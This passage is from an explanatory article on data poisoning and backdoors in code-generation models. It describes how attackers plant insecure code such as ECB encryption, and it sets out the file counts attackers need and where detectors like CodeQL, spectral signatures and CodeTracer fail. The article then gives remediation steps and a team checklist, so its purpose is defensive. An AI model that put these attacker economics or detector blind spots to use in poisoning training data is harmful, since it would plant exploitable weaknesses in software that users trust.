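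A cap is less wasteful because it keeps part of each large repository, though it loses some of the context that makes whole projects valuable. At ten files per repository, an attacker who wanted 250 files in the corpus would need at least 25 repositories. One account can hold many repositories, so the builder should also cap the number of files from each account. An attacker with many accounts can still get around both caps, as the FakeGit campaign shows.

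Fine-tuning needs a much lower cap. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, fine-tuned code-completion models on 80,000 clean files and, for most of their attacks, only 20 planted ones. Those attacks succeeded on 35% to 89% of the prompts they targeted. A cap of 20 files per repository would be strict for pretraining, but it could let a single repository supply all the planted files for a fine-tuning attack.

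### Comparing copies over time

A builder with two copies of a source can study only what changed between them. One useful check is to count the new files that use each known insecure setting and the accounts they come from. If 40 new files a month normally use ECB, from nearly as many accounts, and one month brings 300 from a handful of accounts, someone should read those files. The check only covers settings the builder has thought of in advance, and it works poorly for common mistakes because a few hundred extra examples hardly change the total.

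A company can also search the training data for its own name. The targeted attacks by Schuster and colleagues worked only if the poisoned files contained text that identified the target, such as a copyright notice or the name of an internal module. A program for detecting copied code did not help find these files. It matched an average of 42 lines between a target's files and the poisoned set, and 46 between the target's files and randomly chosen ones. But the researchers expected a search for the identifying text itself to work well. A team can easily run this search for its own project, although nobody can do it centrally for every project.

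### Scanning the code

Static analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep are a natural next step. Gao and colleagues tested CodeQL and three kinds of anomaly detection on eight attacks that planted an unsafe way of generating web pages.

| Method | Share of planted files missed, across the eight attacks |
|---|---|
| CodeQL | 47% to 100% |
| Asking a language model whether the file is malicious | 62% to 89% |
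| K-means clustering | 67% to 91% |
| Spectral clustering | 55% to 91% |

CodeQL missed every planted file in four of the eight attacks, and all four disguised the unsafe code. It caught about half the files in the plainest attacks, so scanning is mainly useful for removing undisguised mistakes.

*Train in Vain* (2026) reports that CodeQL's 33 Java rules raised alerts on 4.3% of clean samples and 4.3% of poisoned ones. This result is starker but less relevant here, because the poison was meant to stop people from training on a code dataset without permission and didn't change what the code did. There was no particular reason to expect a scanner for security weaknesses to detect it.

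*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested Semgrep on a harder case. Its dataset contained 1,610 pairs of a task description and Python code. The poisoned pairs kept an ordinary description but replaced the secure code with an insecure version. Semgrep can analyze short snippets that don't compile, which suits training data, but it missed poisoned samples and flagged good ones.

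### Detectors that look inside a model

Other detectors look for files that have an unusual effect on a model. When a model processes a file, its last layer produces a long list of numbers called a representation. Activation clustering reduces these lists to a few numbers each, sorts the files into two groups and treats one group as poisoned. The spectral-signature method finds the direction in which the representations vary most and gives each file an outlier score:

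score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²,

where R(x) is the file's representation, R̄ is the average over all files and v is the direction of greatest variation. Files with high scores are suspects. Both methods need a model that has already trained on the suspect data, so the builder has to train once to screen the files and again to get a model without them.

Schuster and colleagues tried both methods on their own attacks. They gave the defender access to the attacker's poisoned files, a large advantage that no real builder would have. The table shows some of the results. "SSLv3" is an insecure version of a protocol for protecting internet connections.

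| Model and planted suggestion | Clustering: clean files flagged | Clustering: poisoned files found | Spectral: clean files flagged | Spectral: poisoned files found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB everywhere | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2, ECB in one project | 41.2% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| Pythia-style, ECB everywhere | 87.5% | 100.0% | 54.8% | 39.0% |
| Pythia-style, SSLv3 in one project | 44.5% | 99.7% | 17.8% | 100.0% |

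In the first row, the spectral method flagged clean files slightly more often than poisoned ones, so it was worse than choosing at random. Its best result is in the last row, but even at that false-alarm rate, it would raise about 178,000 false alarms in a corpus of a million clean files and 250 poisoned ones, or roughly 700 for every poisoned file. Schuster and colleagues concluded that the existing defences were largely ineffective.

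Some detectors have done far better. CodeDetector, built by Li and colleagues, found up to 100% of the poisoned samples in their tests. It measures how strongly each token in a file influences the model's output, treats tokens that are both influential and harmful to the model's accuracy as suspected triggers, and removes every sample that contains one. But it looks for particular tokens, and the tests covered tasks such as judging whether code is defective, not writing new code. When Improta tested clustering and spectral signatures on poisoning without a trigger, neither reliably separated poisoned samples from clean ones.

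Training a classifier on known poison didn't solve the problem in *Train in Vain* either. The classifier learned from 100,000 examples, half of them poisoned, but any setting that caught more poison also flagged nearly everything else. A builder with plenty of spare code might use one of these detectors to choose which files a person should read first, but deleting everything it flags would ruin the corpus.

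### What tests of a finished model can show

Standard benchmarks measure whether a model's code works, and a poisoned model's code usually works. Schuster and colleagues poisoned models through the training corpus, and these models were about as accurate as clean ones.

A security benchmark would need prompts that include the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a share f of ordinary prompts, the chance that a test with n random prompts includes it at least once is

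1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it. The chance is practically zero if the trigger is a phrase that the attacker invented.

A better test for insecure completions uses prompts that end where a programmer has to make a security choice. For example, the tester cuts real files off just before the choice of encryption mode and counts how often the model continues with ECB. Running the same prompts on an earlier version of the model shows whether the latest training made insecure completions more common. If none of 300 completions is insecure, the true rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 1%. This estimate doesn't apply to other security choices, or to prompts with a cue that the test left out.

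Such a test can still catch a badly made backdoor. In one of the attacks that Schuster and colleagues made by planting files in the corpus, ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5% of cases in the target project, and its share elsewhere rose from zero to 22.0%. A tester who knew nothing about the target project would have noticed that rise. Teams should also test prompts from their own code, because a backdoor aimed at their project would have its trigger there.

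A bad result alone doesn't prove that a model was poisoned, since the clean GPT-2 model already had ECB among its top five suggestions in every test case. High confidence isn't suspicious by itself, because clean models are also almost certain about many common lines of code.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, which searches for planted behaviour without knowing the trigger. A poisoned model tends to continue the planted code once given its first token, so CodeScan adds one candidate token after another to a set of ordinary prompts and compares the results. It looks for a code structure that keeps recurring, ignoring differences in variable and file names. A language model then judges whether that structure is insecure.

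Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models and report an accuracy above 97%. An earlier scanner, BAIT, compared exact tokens and often flagged ordinary repetition, such as a list of months, as planted code. CodeScan needs only the ability to query the model, so a customer could use it on a closed service. But the tester has to name the kinds of weakness to look for, and the experiments covered three. The scan could presumably also flag a model that learned a strong insecure habit from ordinary public code.

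### Cues that nobody planted

If a tester finds a variable name that makes a model misjudge code whenever it appears, the cause may be a backdoor or a pattern in clean training data. For example, programmers may have used that name mostly in faulty code, so the model learned to treat it as a sign of a fault.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, call these natural backdoors. They searched for them in 44 combinations of model, task and target output, using models from the small CodeBERT to StarCoder and GPT-3.5. The tasks included finding defects, searching for code and repairing it. For each target output y, their software looked for the short string t that made the following average as small as possible:

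average over clean samples x of Loss(f(x + t), y).

Here f(x + t) is the model's output when the string t is added to a sample x, and the loss is small when that output is y. A string with a low average loss therefore pushes the model toward the answer y on many unrelated samples. Testers use the same search to find planted triggers.

Chen and colleagues found natural backdoors throughout the models they studied, including the large ones. The effects were weaker than those of planted triggers but strong enough to matter. They traced the backdoors partly to biased training data and found that the details of the training procedure made little difference. Samples with natural triggers were also harder to distinguish from ordinary samples inside the model, so a detector that looks for outliers is likely to miss them.

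Finding a trigger is therefore not proof of an attack. The tester could train a second model without the suspected files and see whether the trigger still works. If it doesn't, those files were probably responsible, although their author may have meant no harm. Comparing the model with another trained on the same dataset is less informative, because Chen and colleagues found that natural backdoors carry over between such models. The cause may not matter much to users, since an attacker who discovers a natural backdoor can exploit it. The developer should fix a backdoor whether or not someone planted it.

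### Tracing a bad completion with CodeTracer

Once a user reports a specific bad suggestion, the developer knows what to look for. Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer for this situation. It needs the reported prompt, the model's completion and the fine-tuning data, but no records of how each example changed the weights, which developers rarely keep.

Suppose the report concerns a function that encrypts a file in ECB mode. In the first stage, a language model (GPT-4.1 by default) turns the report into what Gao and colleagues call a fingerprint. This structured description contains the type of weakness, a simplified form of the code, an explanation of why the code is unsafe, other ways of writing it, and the unsafe snippet.

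The second stage searches the training data for code that resembles the snippet. A smaller model, UniXcoder, converts the snippet c and each function dᵢ in a training file d into lists of numbers. The file's score is that of its most similar function:

H(c, d) = maxᵢ cos(f(c), f(dᵢ)),

where f is the conversion and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Scoring functions separately prevents a long, harmless file from hiding ten bad lines. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.

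In the third stage, the language model compares each of those 500 files with the fingerprint to determine whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour. When Gao and colleagues removed or simplified one of the three stages, the software missed between 31% and 95% of the planted files.

The full version of CodeTracer missed at most 3% across eight attacks and three kinds of weakness. A trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Gao and colleagues collected 1,080,606 files, but the default search covered only 80,000 of them plus the planted examples. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* incorrectly says that the planted examples went into a pool of more than a million Python files. In a separate test with eight million clean files, CodeTracer missed no more than 2%.

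CodeTracer's false alarms are a bigger problem than the published rate suggests. It wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each experiment, which rounds to 0.00 as a share of 80,000, but the language model never read most of the 80,000 files. In the experiments with 20 planted files, the model read about 480 clean candidates and flagged 5% to 15% of them. More than half of the files on CodeTracer's final list were clean.

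The false alarms are understandable, because CodeTracer looks for code that behaves like the bad completion and doesn't measure whether a file influenced the model. Help Net Security points out that the three weaknesses in the tests are common in benign code. A few dozen false alarms do no harm when the goal is to clean a dataset, and many of those files may be worth removing anyway. But the list isn't enough to accuse someone of an attack. Investigators also need the provenance records to see whether the flagged files share an account or appeared at the same time.

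Help Net Security also questions CodeTracer's reliance on GPT-4.1 in two of its three stages. Gao and colleagues partly answered this by trying five other language models, including Meta's Llama, and CodeTracer missed at most 4% of the planted files with any of them. It missed 5% and 2% in two attacks designed to defeat it. A false report could still mislead it, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person check each report first. They also assumed that the model was clean before fine-tuning, so CodeTracer would search the wrong data if the fault came from pretraining.

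### Removing the files and repairing the model

After tracing the bad files, the developer has to find every copy, including any in other datasets, check what else came from the same accounts, and train again. When Gao and colleagues removed the traced files and measured the attacks again, the success rate was 3% or lower in every case.

To redo fine-tuning, the developer can return to the base model and repeat a fairly short run. The 80,020 files in the usual experiment would total about 164 million tokens if each filled one 2,048-token window. The largest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens, so for a model of that size, repeating the pretraining would take about 1,600 times as much computing as repeating the fine-tuning.

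Saved checkpoints from partway through pretraining are unlikely to help much. If 250 poisoned files are scattered at random through the run, the first one comes, on average, after 0.4% of the training, so restarting from a checkpoint before it means repeating almost everything. Checkpoints can help more if the poisoned files came from a source that the developer used only in a late stage.

Developers therefore have a strong reason to repair a pretrained model instead. Schuster and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which removes the least active parts of the model's last layer and then trains the model on trusted data. In the GPT-2 model with poisoned training data, fine-pruning cut the share of cases in which ECB was the top suggestion from 100% to zero. It also lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in the GPT-2 models and by up to seven in the Pythia-style models, and one planted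 suggestion remained the Pythia-style model's first choice in a third of cases. For natural backdoors, Chen and colleagues found that the most reliable remedy was unlearning, which trains the model to stop responding to a known trigger, so the developer has to find the trigger first.

### What developers and official guidance say

OWASP's 2025 guidance on data poisoning recommends tracking where data came from, keeping versions of datasets and vetting suppliers. It also suggests monitoring the training loss, but a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens would barely change it. In their 2025 report for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues recommend checksums for downloaded datasets and acknowledge that finding poisoned samples in a large corpus may be very difficult. Neither document specifies a length for the hold-back period, a cap per account or an acceptable rate of false alarms.

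Microsoft's advice from November 2026 is more specific but mostly addresses tampered weights. According to Help Net Security, the company recommends comparing every checkpoint with its stated base model. Normal fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while the Lazarus technique developed by Microsoft's researchers makes large changes in a few places. The comparison is unlikely to reveal poisoned training data, which changes the weights through ordinary training.

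Microsoft also recommends testing for hidden triggers and using AI agents for audits. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam objected in ITPro that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for such audits. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, accepts that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

Among model developers, the open projects disclose the most. Outsiders can see, for example, that none of BigCode's published filters is aimed at planted weaknesses. When the developer of a closed model doesn't describe its training data, customers can't tell whether anyone screened the data for poison, how long the developer waited before using new code, or what would happen to the model if someone traced a fault to a public repository.

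### A checklist for a small team

Suppose three programmers want to fine-tune an open model on 20,000 Python files from GitHub. The numbers below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. Download the base model from its original publisher and verify its checksum.
2. Record the repository, account, commit identifier, collection date and checksum for every file, and keep a fixed copy of the dataset.
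3. Use revisions that are at least 90 days old, and drop repositories that have since disappeared.
4. Take at most five files from a repository and ten from an account. An attacker who needs 20 files then needs at least four repositories and two accounts.
5. Run a static analyser. If it flags 4.3% of the files, as CodeQL did with the Java samples, that is 860 files. Reading them at two minutes each would take almost 29 hours, so it makes more sense to replace them.
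6. Search the dataset for the team's own company name, project names and copyright notice. A person should read every match.
7. Write 300 test prompts that each end at a security choice, with half taken from the team's own code. Run them on the model before and after fine-tuning, and investigate any insecure suggestion that became more common.
8. When a user reports a bad completion, save the prompt, the output and the model version. A trace like CodeTracer's might list 45 to 92 files, which one person could read in an afternoon. Remove the bad ones, fine-tune again from the base model and repeat the tests.
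9. Keep reviewing generated code, and don't let an agent run commands with serious consequences unless a person approves them.
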